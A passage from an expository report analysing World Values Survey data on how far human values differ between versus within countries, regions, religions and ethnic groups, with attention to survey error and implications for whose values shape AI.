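| Preference | Closest World Values Survey question | Correlation between country rankings | Countries compared |
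|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | Whether thrift is an important quality for children to learn | 0.09 | 60 |
| Altruism | Whether it is important to do something for the good of society | 0.20 | 35 |
| Risk taking | Whether adventure and taking risks are important | 0.32 | 47 |
| Trust | Whether most people can be trusted | 0.49 | 60 |

The two rankings for patience are almost unrelated. Countries where many parents want their children to learn thrift are hardly more likely than others to have people who will wait a year for a larger payment. Neither survey is necessarily faulty, since wanting children to be thrifty is different from being patient oneself. But a low country share on one question about patience is weak evidence about the share on another, so an inventory of humanity's values needs many differently worded questions on each subject.

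### What a small country share means

A country share of around 10% can reflect a large difference between countries, though many people who quote the within-country finding treat it as negligible. Suppose two countries with equal populations ask their citizens whether to permit assisted dying, and a third say yes in one country and two thirds in the other. Half of all people then say yes, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Each country's proportion is one sixth away from a half, so the between-country variance is (1/6)², or about 0.028, which is only 11% of the total.

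The other 89% of the variation lies within the countries. But one country would vote two to one to forbid assisted dying, and the other would vote two to one to permit it. If either country wrote the rules for both, about two thirds of the other's citizens would live under a rule they oppose.

The country share looks small because variance uses squared distances. If two countries have equal populations and their proportions of yes answers lie equally far above and below 50%, the country share is the square of the gap between them. A gap of 33 percentage points gives a share of about 11%, and a gap of 10 points, which is enough to turn a 45% minority into a 55% majority, gives only 1%. Saucier and colleagues repeat a warning from other psychologists that squared measures make effects look misleadingly small. They found country shares of around 10% for most kinds of item, which are medium-sized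 effects by the usual conventions in psychology.

The next table applies this to the topics in the wave 7 analysis. The middle column shows how two equal countries would have to split on a yes/no question to produce each country share. The right-hand column uses the normal curve from the previous section. For a country whose average is above the world's by one standard deviation of the countries' averages, it shows how many people hold a view in the lowest 10% of humanity.

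| Topic | Country share | Yes answers in two equal countries | People in the country who share the view of humanity's lowest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | 22% and 78% | 1.3% |
| Religion | 26% | 25% and 75% | 1.9% |
| Migration, corruption | 17% | 29% and 71% | 3.1% |
| Economy | 13% | 32% and 68% | 3.9% |
| Science and technology | 9% | 35% and 65% | 4.9% |

On sexuality, a country with typical internal variety has 69% of humanity's spread, but the table's right-hand column implies that a view held by one person in ten worldwide would be held there by about one in 75. Even on science and technology, where the country has 91% of humanity's spread, the share of people holding such a view would be about half the worldwide share. These figures are illustrations, but they show that the choice of which country decides matters most on topics such as sex and religion, where people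 most often want laws to reflect their own convictions.

When the country share is small, a person's country is a weak predictor of their answer. With a country share of 12%, the average squared distance between the answers of two people picked at random from the whole world is only about 14% larger than between those of two people from the same country. Someone who assumes that a stranger from abroad must have alien values, or that a compatriot must have familiar ones, will often be wrong. But laws and the rules that govern an AI system usually depend on majorities and averages, and those can differ a great deal between populations even when their members' values mostly overlap.

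### The claim that two dimensions explain 70% of the variance

The World Values Survey's famous map places countries along Inglehart's two dimensions, and the organization says that human belief systems "boil down to these two major dimensions of cross-cultural variation". The map is often accompanied by the claim that the two dimensions explain more than 70% of the cross-national variance in ten indicators. That percentage is a share of the differences between countries and leaves out the differences within them. It therefore doesn't show that 70% of the variation in human values lies between countries, or that two numbers capture most of what anyone believes.

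The word "cross-national" rules out both conclusions. To produce the figure, analysts first replace each country's answers with its average on each of the ten questions. With 65 countries, the answers of more than 60,000 people become a table of 65 rows and ten columns. This step removes all the disagreement within countries. The analysts then use factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores that reproduce most of the differences in a table. Two scores per country reproduce over 70% of the differences among the 65 rows.

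The figure is therefore a percentage of B, the between-country part, not of B + W. If the ten questions have an average country share of 25%, which would be high, the two dimensions account for about 70% of that 25%, or about 18% of the variation among people. With a country share of 12%, they account for about 8%.

The two kinds of percentage can be far apart. Suppose that in one country 30% of people say yes to a question about God and 30% say yes to a question about divorce, and that in another country of equal size both figures are 70%. Suppose also that the two opinions are unrelated within each country. A single dimension then explains 100% of the variance between the countries' averages, because each country's average is the same on both questions. But the country share of each question is only 16%. Knowing that a person said yes to the question about God, but not where they live,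 raises the chance of a yes on divorce only from 50% to 58%.

The 70% also depends on the ten questions, which the survey's researchers picked because they represent the two dimensions well. *Exploring the Unknown* (2011) reports a broader test, published by Inglehart in 1997, in which the two dimensions still accounted for over half of the cross-national variance in more than twenty variables, ranging from politics to sexual behaviour. The same dimensions appeared when researchers repeated the analysis of the 1990–1991 data on the 1995–1998 surveys, with 23 additional countries.

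So the map is a good guide to how national averages differ, and a country's position on it helps predict its average answer to questions the map does not use. But two countries at opposite corners could still have millions of citizens who agree with each other about nearly everything.

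## Measuring many questions at once, and testing whether countries are the right groups

A country share describes one question at a time, even when it is averaged over a hundred questions. But people hold many views at once, and small differences on each of dozens of questions can together make two populations easy to tell apart. Geneticists argued about this problem in connection with human races.

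### Lewontin's finding and Edwards's reply

In 1972 the geneticist Richard Lewontin published an analysis of 17 genes, mostly for blood groups and blood proteins, in populations from around the world. About 85% of the variation lay within single populations, and only about 6% lay between the seven races he had sorted them into. He concluded that racial classification had virtually no genetic significance. In 2003 the statistician and geneticist A. W. F. Edwards accepted the 85% but called the conclusion "Lewontin's fallacy". Lewontin had calculated the figure gene by gene and averaged the results. If many genes each differ slightly in frequency between two populations, someone who looks at all of them together can often tell which population a person comes from.

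The survey finding about values has the same form as Lewontin's, and Edwards's reply applies to it too. Suppose two countries are the same size, the country share is 10% on every question, and answers within each country follow a normal curve. Suppose also that country B's average is higher than country A's on every question, and that within each country a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to another.

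On any single question, the two countries' averages are two thirds of a within-country standard deviation apart. The best way to guess a person's country from one answer is to say B if the answer is above the midpoint between the averages, and A otherwise. This guess is wrong 37% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Averaging a person's answers to ten questions cancels much of what is peculiar to that person and lowers the error rate to 15%. With forty questions, it falls to 2%.

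Real answers are correlated, which usually makes additional questions less useful. Someone who believes in heaven probably believes in hell, so asking about hell as well reveals little. If any two answers have a correlation of r within each country, n questions are as informative as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The result never exceeds 1/r, however large n is. With a correlation of 0.3, a questionnaire of any length is equivalent to at most about 3.3 independent questions.

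| Number of questions | Wrong guesses, independent answers | Wrong guesses, correlation of 0.1 | Wrong guesses, correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 10 | 15% | 22% | 29% |
| 40 | 2% | 17% | 28% |
| No limit | 0% | 15% | 27% |

Correlation can also help the guesser. Suppose that in both countries religious people tend to be proud of their nation, but people in B are on average more religious and less proud than people in A. Someone who is religious and not proud is unusual in either country, but is much more likely to come from B.

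Lewontin's figure and Edwards's are compatible. Across all forty independent questions, 90% of the variation lies within the two countries. A person's forty answers are closer overall to a random foreigner's than to a random compatriot's about 24% of the time, although the guesser can identify either person's country with 98% accuracy. On a single question, the foreigner is closer 46% of the time.

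But the number of questions greatly affects how common B's typical outlook is in A. On one question, a quarter of the people in A answer at or above B's average. On the average of forty independent questions, only about one person in 80,000 in A scores as high as the typical person in B. That share rises to about 3% if the answers have a correlation of 0.1, and about 12% if the correlation is 0.3. So if A took sole control of advanced AI, nearly every individual opinion common in B would still have many supporters in A, but few of them might share the overall outlook of an ordinary citizen of B.

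### Guessing a person's country from real answers

Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, tried this on the sixth wave of the World Values Survey. For each of 59 other countries, they trained a model to tell its people from Americans, using up to 189 questions. Each model combined many small decision trees, each added to reduce the errors of those before it. They trained each model on three quarters of the respondents and tested whether it could identify the countries of the rest. Each comparison used equal numbers of respondents from the two countries, so random guessing would have been right half the time.

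The models were right 95.5% of the time on average, and about 90% of the time even for the country hardest to distinguish from the United States. For comparisons between China and each other country, the average was 97.8%. Much of this accuracy came from a few questions. In about half of the comparisons involving the United States, the most useful question was about signing petitions, which is a behavior rather than a value and depends on whether people's country has petitions to sign. In roughly 70% of the comparisons involving China, the most useful question was about religion.

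A model can also use differences that have nothing to do with what people think, such as a translation that makes one answer sound more attractive. The 95.5% therefore probably overstates how distinctive people's values are. Liew and colleagues ran a narrower test with ten questions about basic values, such as the importance of being rich or following tradition. They first subtracted each person's average answer to reduce the effect of people using the scale differently. The models then correctly distinguished Americans from Japanese 73% of the time, Americans from Chinese 75%, and Japanese from Chinese 82%.

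The error rates of 18% to 27% are higher than the 15% in the example with ten independent questions, and far higher than the 4.5% for the long questionnaire, so basic values alone leave a person's country quite uncertain. On these ten questions, Japan and China were easier to tell apart from each other than either was from the United States, which counts against treating East Asia as one bloc.

### How cultural distance works

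Cultural distance, which Muthukrishna and colleagues used to compare Brazil and Turkey with the United States, also comes from genetics. Population geneticists use a fixation index to measure how far two populations have separated. At each location in the genome, people carry one of several variants, such as those for blue or brown eyes, and the index compares how common each variant is in the two populations. The cultural version treats a survey question as the location and the possible answers as the variants. In genetics, random mating across both populations would produce a distance of 0. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* explains that the cultural equivalent is everyone learning from everyone else, with nothing making the groups diverge.

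The calculation for one question compares two probabilities. T is the chance that two people picked from both populations combined give different answers, and W is the chance that two people picked from the same population do:

distance = (T − W) / T

In the earlier example about assisted dying, where a third of one country and two thirds of the other say yes, T is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5, and W is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.44. The distance is 0.11, the same as the country share.

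However, the article also prints a formula for questions with several possible answers that gives a different result. It divides the between-group variance in proportions by the total variance, but calculates the between-group variance by dividing by the number of groups minus one. With two groups, that means dividing by one instead of two, which doubles the distance in the example to 0.22. Two populations that disagreed completely would have a distance of 2, although the article gives the maximum as 1. An illustration in the article shows a distance of 0.11, which fits the formula with T and W, but it is unclear from the main text which formula produced the published country figures.

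Other studies don't settle the question either. For two countries picked at random, the share of variation that lies between them is on average only about half the share for a large set of countries, because the two countries' averages lie closer to their own midpoint than to the world average. The average country share of 12% that Saucier and colleagues found would therefore imply about 6% for a typical pair. The published distances from the United States average 0.113 over 79 countries, which fits the 6% only if those distances are twice the true shares. But the wave 7 topic averages, which run from 9% to 31%, would fit either formula. Anyone who needs exact percentages would first need to check the code that Muthukrishna and colleagues released. The distances can still be used to compare countries with each other.

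### Distances between countries

Muthukrishna and colleagues used answers to the World Values Survey from 170,247 people, collected in 2005–2009 and 2010–2014. The respondents came from 80 countries, which are home to about 85% of the world's population. The researchers left out demographic questions and questions specific to one region, such as those about confidence in the North American Free Trade Agreement.

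They also simplified the answers, because people in some countries choose extreme answers more readily than people elsewhere. They merged "very important" with "rather important", and "not very important" with "not at all important". They kept any midpoint as a separate answer, and no question had more than four answers after merging. The distances measure how far countries take opposite sides on questions, but not differences in how strongly people hold a view. If everyone in one country called religion very important and everyone in another called it rather important, the distance on that question would be zero.

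| Country | Distance from the United States | 95% interval | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.025–0.028 | 0.135 |
| Britain | 0.046 | 0.043–0.051 | 0.172 |
| Germany | 0.080 | 0.078–0.084 | 0.114 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.091–0.097 | 0.106 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.112–0.119 | 0.118 |
| China | 0.150 | 0.146–0.155 | – |
| Indonesia | 0.178 | 0.173–0.184 | 0.167 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.228–0.241 | 0.186 |

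Muthukrishna and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping. They drew 1,000 new samples at random from the existing respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculated the distances each time. The results varied little, so chance differences in who was interviewed hardly affect the figures. The intervals do not cover errors that would recur in every sample, such as those caused by a poor translation or by missing a group that interviewers could not reach.

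A separate test of how much the choice of questions matters recalculated the distances 10,000 times, each time with a random half of the questionnaire. The new distances from the United States had a correlation of 0.95 with the originals and typically differed from them by 0.013. Britain would therefore nearly always remain closer to the United States than Germany is, but Germany and India, whose distances from the United States differ by only 0.013, could change places. The distances from China were less stable, with a correlation of 0.87 and a typical difference of 0.026. This test cannot show the effect of topics missing from the World Values Survey, because they are also missing from any half of its questions.

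Some of the distances from the United States are surprising. India is closer than Japan, Sweden (0.115) and Norway (0.124), and Singapore (0.038) is closer than Britain. An alliance of rich democracies would therefore not necessarily consist of the countries whose people answer most like Americans.

Two countries' distances from a third are also a poor guide to how far they are from each other. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States (0.115 and 0.102) and about equally far from China (0.186 and 0.182). But they are 0.261 from each other, farther apart than the United States and Egypt. An alliance that included both would cover a wider range of opinion than their distances from the United States suggest.

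The average distance from China to the other 79 countries is 0.157, compared with 0.113 for the United States. This average gives Andorra as much weight as India, so it doesn't describe humanity, but it suggests that the typical country's answers are closer to America's than to China's. Part of the reason is probably China's unusual lack of religion, which also distinguished Chinese respondents in the classification study.

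American answers also vary a lot, which lowers distances just as it lowers a country share. Muthukrishna and colleagues compared their results with another researcher's index of how much answers vary within each country. The index had a correlation of −0.75 with distance from the United States, so countries with more varied answers tend to be closer to the United States. Its correlation with distance from China was only −0.12. Greater variation alone would have brought these countries closer to China too, so they also seem to resemble the United States in what their people think.

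All the distances are below 0.3, which Muthukrishna and colleagues take as a sign that cultures have more in common than separates them. But cultural distance is an average over questions, so Edwards's objection applies to it too. Asking twice as many questions with the same differences between countries would leave the distance unchanged but make it easier to guess which country a person is from. The two measures mostly agree, with a correlation of 0.76 across countries between the accuracy of the models in Liew and colleagues' study and distance from the United States. India is an exception, because its distance from the United States is moderate but it was among the four countries that the models could most easily distinguish. A model can rely on a few decisive questions or unusual combinations of answers, which an average over the whole questionnaire dilutes.

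Like an average country share, the average distance hides differences between topics. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Cultural and Psychological Distance*, the online tool that accompanies the measure can calculate separate distances for topics such as law, politics and sexuality. Someone worried about how AI systems would handle sexual morality would be better served by the distance for that topic. The underlying answers are also old, and *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) found that countries' values moved further apart between 1981 and 2022.

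### Regions within large countries

The same calculation works for any two groups, including regions of one country. Muthukrishna and colleagues compared regions with at least 100 respondents in four large populations. The average distance between regions was:

| Population | Average distance between its regions |
|---|---|
| India | 0.11 |
| European Union | 0.09 |
| China | 0.05 |
| United States | 0.01 |

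On average, two regions of India are about as far apart in values as the United States and Japan, and further apart than India as a whole and the United States. Treating India as a single unit therefore combines populations that differ as much as many pairs of countries do. Two regions of China are about as far apart as the United States and Britain.

The American figure is less than half the distance between the United States and Canada, and some of it may be due to chance. If two regions had identical opinions and 100 respondents each, sampling error alone would produce a distance of about 0.005 with the formula that uses T and W, and 0.01 with the other. Chance matters much less for India's 0.11, though regional differences in language and translation could have inflated that figure.

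Muthukrishna and colleagues describe the United States as relatively homogeneous on this evidence. Its regions are similar to one another, but the people within them still differ. A low distance between Texas and New England would mean that each contains a similar mix of opinions, and that mix could be very wide. Because the regions are similar, it would matter little for the average American's values which one had the most influence over AI. In India, the choice of region could matter as much as a choice between countries.

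### Religion

Religions cross borders, so they could group people by their values better than countries do. In *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries*, White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan (2021) used data from 243,118 people in 88 countries to calculate cultural distances between religious groups within and across countries. People who shared a religious tradition and a level of commitment to it were more alike than people who did not, even when they lived in different countries. This remained true after White and colleagues removed the openly religious questions, so people who share a religion also tend to share opinions on other subjects. Non-religious people in different countries also resembled each other.

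But a person's country predicted their answers better than their religion did. Muslims share some of their outlook across borders, so a state's Muslim minority partly represents the views of Muslims in Indonesia or Egypt, but only imperfectly. Counting the religions present in a state would overstate how well it represents their members elsewhere.

Religion and country are also hard to separate where one state contains nearly all the followers of a religion. The London School of Economics' summary of the study, *religion binds people culturally across geographic borders*, reports that Christians, Jews and Buddhists were quite similar to non-religious people on many questions, whereas Hindus were far from them. Since about 94% of Hindus live in India, that distance may be due as much to India as to Hinduism. The cause makes little difference to the question of who controls AI, because a state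 without many Indians would lack most of that outlook either way.

People of the same denomination also differ between countries in how religious they are. In *Religion and global cultural diversity*, Bentzen, Knudsen and colleagues adapted the measure of cultural distance to compare many countries at once, and applied it to answers from 599,313 people in 117 countries about what matters in life. The importance of religion varied five to ten times as much between countries as the importance of family, politics or work. Even after they removed the differences between denominations, religious values varied more between countries than the other values did. So a state could have the same mix of denominations as the world and still be much more or less devout than humanity as a whole.

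### Ethnic groups

Many people assume that a country with many ethnic groups must also have widely varying values. If so, ethnic groups might be better groups to compare than countries, and an ethnically diverse country would have a good claim to represent humanity. *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2015) tested this assumption with answers from 76 countries between 1981 and 2008. For each country and question, it tested whether ethnic group helped predict a person's answer after accounting for age, sex, education and income. Chance alone would produce a positive result on about 5% of questions.

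Ethnicity helped predict answers to 43% of the questions. The figure was 67% in South Asia, 62% in sub-Saharan Africa and only 17% in Latin America. But only 1–2% of the variance within a country lay between its ethnic groups. Both results can hold because a sample of 1,500 people can reveal a difference that explains very little of how individuals vary. When Desmet and colleagues used countries as the groups instead, the share of variance between groups was about five times as large.

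They also measured the variety of values in each country by the chance that two random people there would answer a random question differently. This variety was unrelated to ethnic diversity across countries, so a state can't claim to contain humanity's values just because its citizens belong to many ethnic groups.

The worldwide average has large exceptions. In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew interviewed 759 people from pastoral peoples in Kenya about 49 beliefs and practices. Distances between ethnic groups ranged from 0.087 to 0.215, compared with 0.002 to 0.058 between clans or territorial sections of one group. The largest distance between these Kenyan groups is close to the distance between the United States and Egypt. The contrast with 1–2% is partly due to method, because Handley and Mathew studied traits chosen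 for these societies and their figures are for pairs of groups. Still, a national sample of 1,500 Kenyans would contain few members of each of these peoples, and they would not be visible in an average over 76 countries.

Small differences between ethnic groups can also have serious consequences. Desmet and colleagues found that civil war was more likely where ethnicity and values overlapped more, even though the overlap was small everywhere. Neither ethnic diversity nor variety of values did much to predict civil war on its own, and variety of values, if anything, went with less of it. People seem able to live with neighbours who disagree with them, but less so when the disagreement follows group lines. The same could be true between countries. A country share of 10% might cause more conflict over the control of AI than its size suggests, because the disagreement would follow the line between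 those who control AI and those who do not.

### Groups formed from the answers themselves

Another approach is to ignore labels such as country, religion and ethnicity, and group people by their survey answers. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023), in *Endogenous Partitions*, did this separately in 81 countries, using about 200 questions in each. They condensed each person's answers into a few underlying scores, such as one that mainly reflected religious belief. Then they used a clustering program to divide each country's respondents into two groups, making the members of each group as similar as possible.

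They measured success by how much smaller the average squared difference between two people becomes when both come from the same group. This equals the share of variance between groups. The averages for two scores per person are:

| Way of dividing a country | Share of variance between the groups |
|---|---|
| Two groups formed from the answers | 41.5% |
| Religion | 13.4% |
| Political party | 9.0% |
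| Ethnicity | 3.4% |
| Gender | 1.3% |

The 41.5% figure depends heavily on using two scores, which leave out most of the variation in the original answers. With one score, the average is 68.5%. With 75 scores, which retain nearly all the variation, the figure for single countries is about 4% in China, 7% in Germany and 11% in Colombia.

A country can also have a high percentage without being divided into two camps. If everyone's scores formed a single bell curve, cutting it in half at the average would put 64% of the variance between the halves. With two unrelated scores of equal importance, the best cut would put 32% between the halves. The average of 41.5% is therefore about what a program would find in a population whose outlooks vary gradually. Thailand's 69% is higher than a single bell curve could produce, so Thais may form separate camps.

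In the United States, the program separated a more religious and conservative group, about two thirds of the population, from a more secular and liberal one. Differences between these groups accounted for around 40% of the variance throughout four decades. The parties came to match the groups more closely, and the share of variance between supporters of different parties rose from less than 5% before 2000 to about 15% in the 2010s. What American control of AI would mean for values therefore depends more on which party governs than it did in the 1990s.

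Although people sort themselves by outlook within every country, countries are not obviously worse units than groups built to capture those differences. When nearly all the variation is included, even the best division of a single country into two groups typically captures no more than about a tenth of it. Differences between countries account for about as much of the variation across a whole questionnaire. However, this comparison favours countries because it sets dozens of them against only two groups.

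Desmet and colleagues also pooled respondents from the United States, China and Zimbabwe and used the program to sort them into three groups based only on their answers. The groups largely matched the countries. One contained 96.5% of the Chinese, another 98.2% of the Zimbabweans, and the third 79.5% of the Americans. Most of the other Americans fell into the group with the Zimbabweans. This was an easy test because the countries are far apart, and France, Belgium and the Netherlands would probably have been much harder to separate.

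A similar test on Germans in 1997 produced a less clear result. The program divided them into two groups, and 76.7% of the East Germans fell into the same one. East and West Germans differed most on questions about politics and institutions, as their former governments had. Four decades under separate states had apparently created some of the difference in values that normally separates two nations. If so, states are useful units for comparing values partly because they shape their citizens' values.

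## Allowing for survey error, missing people and change over time

The country shares and cultural distances above assume that every answer accurately reports what someone thinks. But people mishear questions, guess, use answer scales in habitual ways and sometimes hide their opinions, and surveys miss some people. Some of these errors make the country share too low, and others too high.

### Random error in people's answers

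Someone who finds divorce mostly acceptable might answer 7 today and 5 or 8 next month without having changed their mind. Among 1,200 respondents, such errors raise answers about as often as they lower them, so they nearly cancel out in the country's average. But they inflate the variation within the country, because variance uses squared distances, which are never negative and so can't cancel out. Random error therefore makes the country share too low, since it hardly affects the variation between countries.

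Suppose the observed country share is 15%. Out of a total variance of 100, 15 lies between countries and 85 within them. If half of the 85 is noise, the real variation within countries is 42.5, the real total is 57.5, and the corrected country share is 15/57.5, or 26%. In symbols, with B and W as before and e for the fraction of the within-country variance that is noise:

corrected country share = B / (B + (1 − e) × W)

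| Observed country share | A quarter of W is noise | Half is noise | Three quarters is noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 10% | 17% |
| 10% | 13% | 18% | 31% |
| 15% | 19% | 26% | 41% |
| 30% | 36% | 46% | 63% |

Even after this correction, most variation usually still lies within countries. If the observed between-country share is 15%, noise would have to make up 82% of the within-country variance for the two shares to be equal. For sexuality, where the wave 7 analysis found a between-country share of 31%, noise would have to make up 55%.

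To measure the noise, researchers can ask the same people the same question twice. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.5 within each country, about half of the within-country variance is noise. This estimate can be too low if the interviews are only days apart, because people may remember and repeat a careless answer, and too high if they are years apart, because some people will have changed their minds. Researchers can't do this with the World Values Survey because, as Jackson and Medvedev note, it interviews different people in each wave. So the "half" in the example is an assumption.

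The right correction probably also differs between topics, because people know how often they pray, but many have never thought about how much of industry the state should own. If a quarter of the within-country variance is noise for religion and 60% is noise for the economy, the wave 7 between-country shares of 26% and 13% rise to 32% and 27%. Some of the gap between topics in the earlier tables may therefore reflect how firmly people hold their opinions.

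Noise may also differ between countries. The supplement to *Cultural Churn*, a preprint on how fast national cultures change, describes a search for careless respondents in the World Values Survey that relied mainly on runs of identical answers. Someone who gives the same answer to all ten questions based on Schwartz's values probably isn't thinking about them, since some of those values conflict. Richer countries tended to have better data by this measure. If other kinds of careless answering follow the same pattern, surveys exaggerate the variety of opinion in poor countries compared with rich ones.

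### Answering habits, translation and comparison with compatriots

Some people tend to choose the ends of a scale, and some agree with almost any statement. These habits add to within-country variation when they differ among people in one country, and to between-country variation when they differ between whole countries. A second interview won't reveal them, because the same person shows the same habit each time. When Saucier and colleagues adjusted for answering habits, the average share of variation between countries fell from 12% to 10%, so the habits seem to have inflated that share in their data.

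Translation errors also tend to inflate the country share. A word for "obedience" might suggest good manners in one language and servility in another. This shifts the answers of everyone who hears the second version in the same direction, so interviewing more people doesn't remove the error. Suppose the real variance on a ten-point question is 8 within countries and 1 between them, which is a country share of 11%. If translation moves each country's average up or down by about half a point, regardless of what people there think, the share rises to 14%. If it moves the averages by a full point, the share rises to 20%.

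Differences in how interviewers work have a similar effect. When the survey asks which qualities children should learn, respondents may choose at most five. Jackson and Medvedev found that 20,380 people, 5% of their sample, had chosen more. Excluding them did not change the results, but their answers show that interviewers did not apply even a simple rule everywhere.

*Cultural Churn* gives a rough idea of how large such errors can be by applying the measure of cultural distance to the same country at two times. Among rich countries, the distance between the fifth and sixth waves ranged from 0.006 for Australia to 0.019 for South Korea, and was 0.008 for the United States. For India it was 0.100, slightly more than the distance between India and the United States. Indians' values are unlikely to have changed that much in a few years, so changes in the sample, the languages or the fieldwork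 probably account for much of it. Egypt's 0.088 is more plausibly real change, because the country had a revolution between the two surveys. The preprint's index of careless answering had no clear relation to these distances, but that index would not detect a new translation or a different choice of districts.

The measured country share may also be too low because people judge themselves against their compatriots. Fischer and Schwartz rejected this as an explanation of their findings, but even a mild form of it would matter. If it moved every country's average answer 30% closer to the world average, the between-country variance would fall to 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of its real size. A real country share of 26% would then appear as 15%, even if the answers contained no noise.

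### Whether a scale measures the same thing everywhere

Researchers often combine several questions into a scale, such as one for how much people value self-expression. They usually assume that an underlying outlook produces the answers:

answer = starting point + slope × outlook + error

Each question has a starting point, which is the answer someone with an outlook of zero would give, and a slope, which is how much the answer changes when the outlook changes. Researchers test for measurement invariance by checking whether these are the same in every country. If only the slopes match, they can compare how the outlook relates to other things, such as education. To compare countries' averages, they traditionally require the starting points to match too. If the starting points differ, two equally tolerant people could give different answers about homosexuality because one lives where it is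 a crime, and the scale would show a difference in outlook that does not exist.

Scales that cover many countries often fail tests of whether their scores can be compared between countries. In 2015 the political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested the World Values Survey's self-expression scale and concluded that its scores were not comparable across most countries. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (2016), Rudnev describes his own earlier attempt, in which the countries differed so much that the program could not fit a model.

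Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who developed much of the theory behind the scale, replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* that a scale can be valid even if its questions don't correlate with each other in the same way everywhere. Welzel (2016), in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, argues that it matters more whether a country's score is related to other things as theory predicts. On this view, if countries with high scores for self-expression are also richer and more democratic, the scale must be measuring something real.

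Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) also argue mathematically in *Non-Invariance?* that, because answer scales have ends, questions can't correlate equally strongly in countries with very different averages. If half the people in a country say yes to each of two questions, the correlation can be as high as 1, because the same people may say yes to both. If 95% say yes to one question and 50% to the other in another country, the correlation there can't exceed 0.23, because nearly half the people must say yes to one and no to the other. The test would find a difference even if everyone in both countries understood the questions in the same way, so a failed test is weak evidence that people understood them differently.

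Welzel's side also disputes that a single outlook must lie behind the answers. In *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, Bratt (2025) explains that a survey can measure how much people drink by adding up their beer, wine and spirits, whether or not beer drinkers also drink wine. A scale of self-expression could likewise add up separate attitudes. Finally, Welzel's side argues that most error is random and disappears when researchers average a country's answers.

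Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, respond that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. They and other defenders of the test point out that a relation between scores and, say, democracy is unreliable if the scores aren't comparable. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) take a middle position in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*. They agree that researchers shouldn't rely on one statistical tool, but argue against Welzel that scores can be systematically biased even when there is evidence that they are valid.

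Bratt tested how much the dispute matters in practice, using questions about trust in other people and in political institutions that 546,954 people in 39 countries answered for the European Social Survey. Simple averages gave almost the same country scores as a model that allowed for differences in starting points and slopes, but they made the scores look more precise than they were. Bratt also showed that a scale can pass the test and still not be comparable. His result is reassuring about trust in Europe, but translation and custom vary more across the world, and answers about sex or religion may be less comparable between countries than answers about trust.

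Someone who wants to know which countries value self-expression most can accept Welzel's argument, but estimating what fraction of humanity's variation lies between countries also requires the sizes of the differences to be right. Suppose people in rich countries are readier to give tolerant answers to an interviewer than equally tolerant people in poor countries. The scores would still rank countries in roughly the right order, and their correlation with wealth would be even higher than it should be. But the differences between countries would look too large, and so would the country share.

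### Fear of answering frankly

People in an autocracy may give the answer they think the authorities want. The usual way to detect this is a list experiment. Researchers show half the respondents a list of harmless statements, and show the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals their own opinion of the sensitive one. If the first half agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the second half with 2.0, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement.

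*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) used this method and found that support for the Chinese Communist Party was between 50% and 70% in list experiments, compared with over 90% when respondents were asked directly. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) found much less concealment in Russia. Its list experiments in early 2015 put support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, within ten percentage points of the figure from direct questions. Because the two results differ so much, there is no standard correction for autocracies. The Russian figure also predates the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the harsher repression that came with it.

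When people hide their views, they can greatly inflate a country share, because their country looks more united and often more unusual than it is. In a hypothetical democracy, 50% of people support the government and say so. In an autocracy of equal size, 60% support it but 92% say they do.

| | Variance within countries | Variance between countries | Country share |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people say | 0.162 | 0.044 | 21% |
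| What people think | 0.245 | 0.003 | 1% |

The effect is different if the official line is a view that most people elsewhere also express, such as that democracy is good. Conformity then brings the autocracy's average closer to the world's but also hides disagreement inside the country, so the country share could rise or fall.

These experiments concern a political attitude, support for rulers. Few people in China need to fear the state when they say whether thrift is important. But interviews usually take place in the respondent's home, where family or neighbours may be listening. Where it is dangerous to leave one's religion or to defend homosexuality, some people who disagree with the majority will give the majority's answer. Concealment could therefore explain part of the high country shares for religion and sexuality. Correcting for it would lower those shares, whereas correcting for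 noise raises them.

List experiments can't correct a whole survey. They estimate what proportion of a group agrees but not what any individual thinks, so researchers can't use them to study combinations of views. They are also imprecise, since chance typically moves the result by four or five percentage points with 1,000 people in each half of the sample. Each additional sensitive question also needs its own experiment.

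### People and questions that surveys leave out

A survey that misses whole countries usually understates the country share if those countries are unusual. Suppose the observed country share is 15%, and the missing countries contain a tenth of humanity and are as varied as the others. If their combined average is half a worldwide standard deviation from everyone else's, including them raises the share to 17%. If it is a full standard deviation away, the share rises to 22%. A missing tenth therefore can't overturn the general finding. But it could include the only people who hold certain views, and statistical adjustment can't recover views that nobody has recorded. North Koreans, for example, have never taken part in the World Values Survey.

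When a survey misses people within a country, the error goes the other way, because the country tends to look more uniform than it is. The survey covers adults in private households, so it leaves out prisoners, soldiers in barracks, people in refugee camps and people sleeping on the street. Jackson and Medvedev add that it may sometimes neglect indigenous populations. Some survey teams also avoid remote regions and war zones. India is probably the most important case because of its size. Its regions differ widely in values, and the 2023 interviews, held only in Hindi, will have missed many people in the south and east. The survey also leaves out children in every country, and they make up about three in ten of the world's people.

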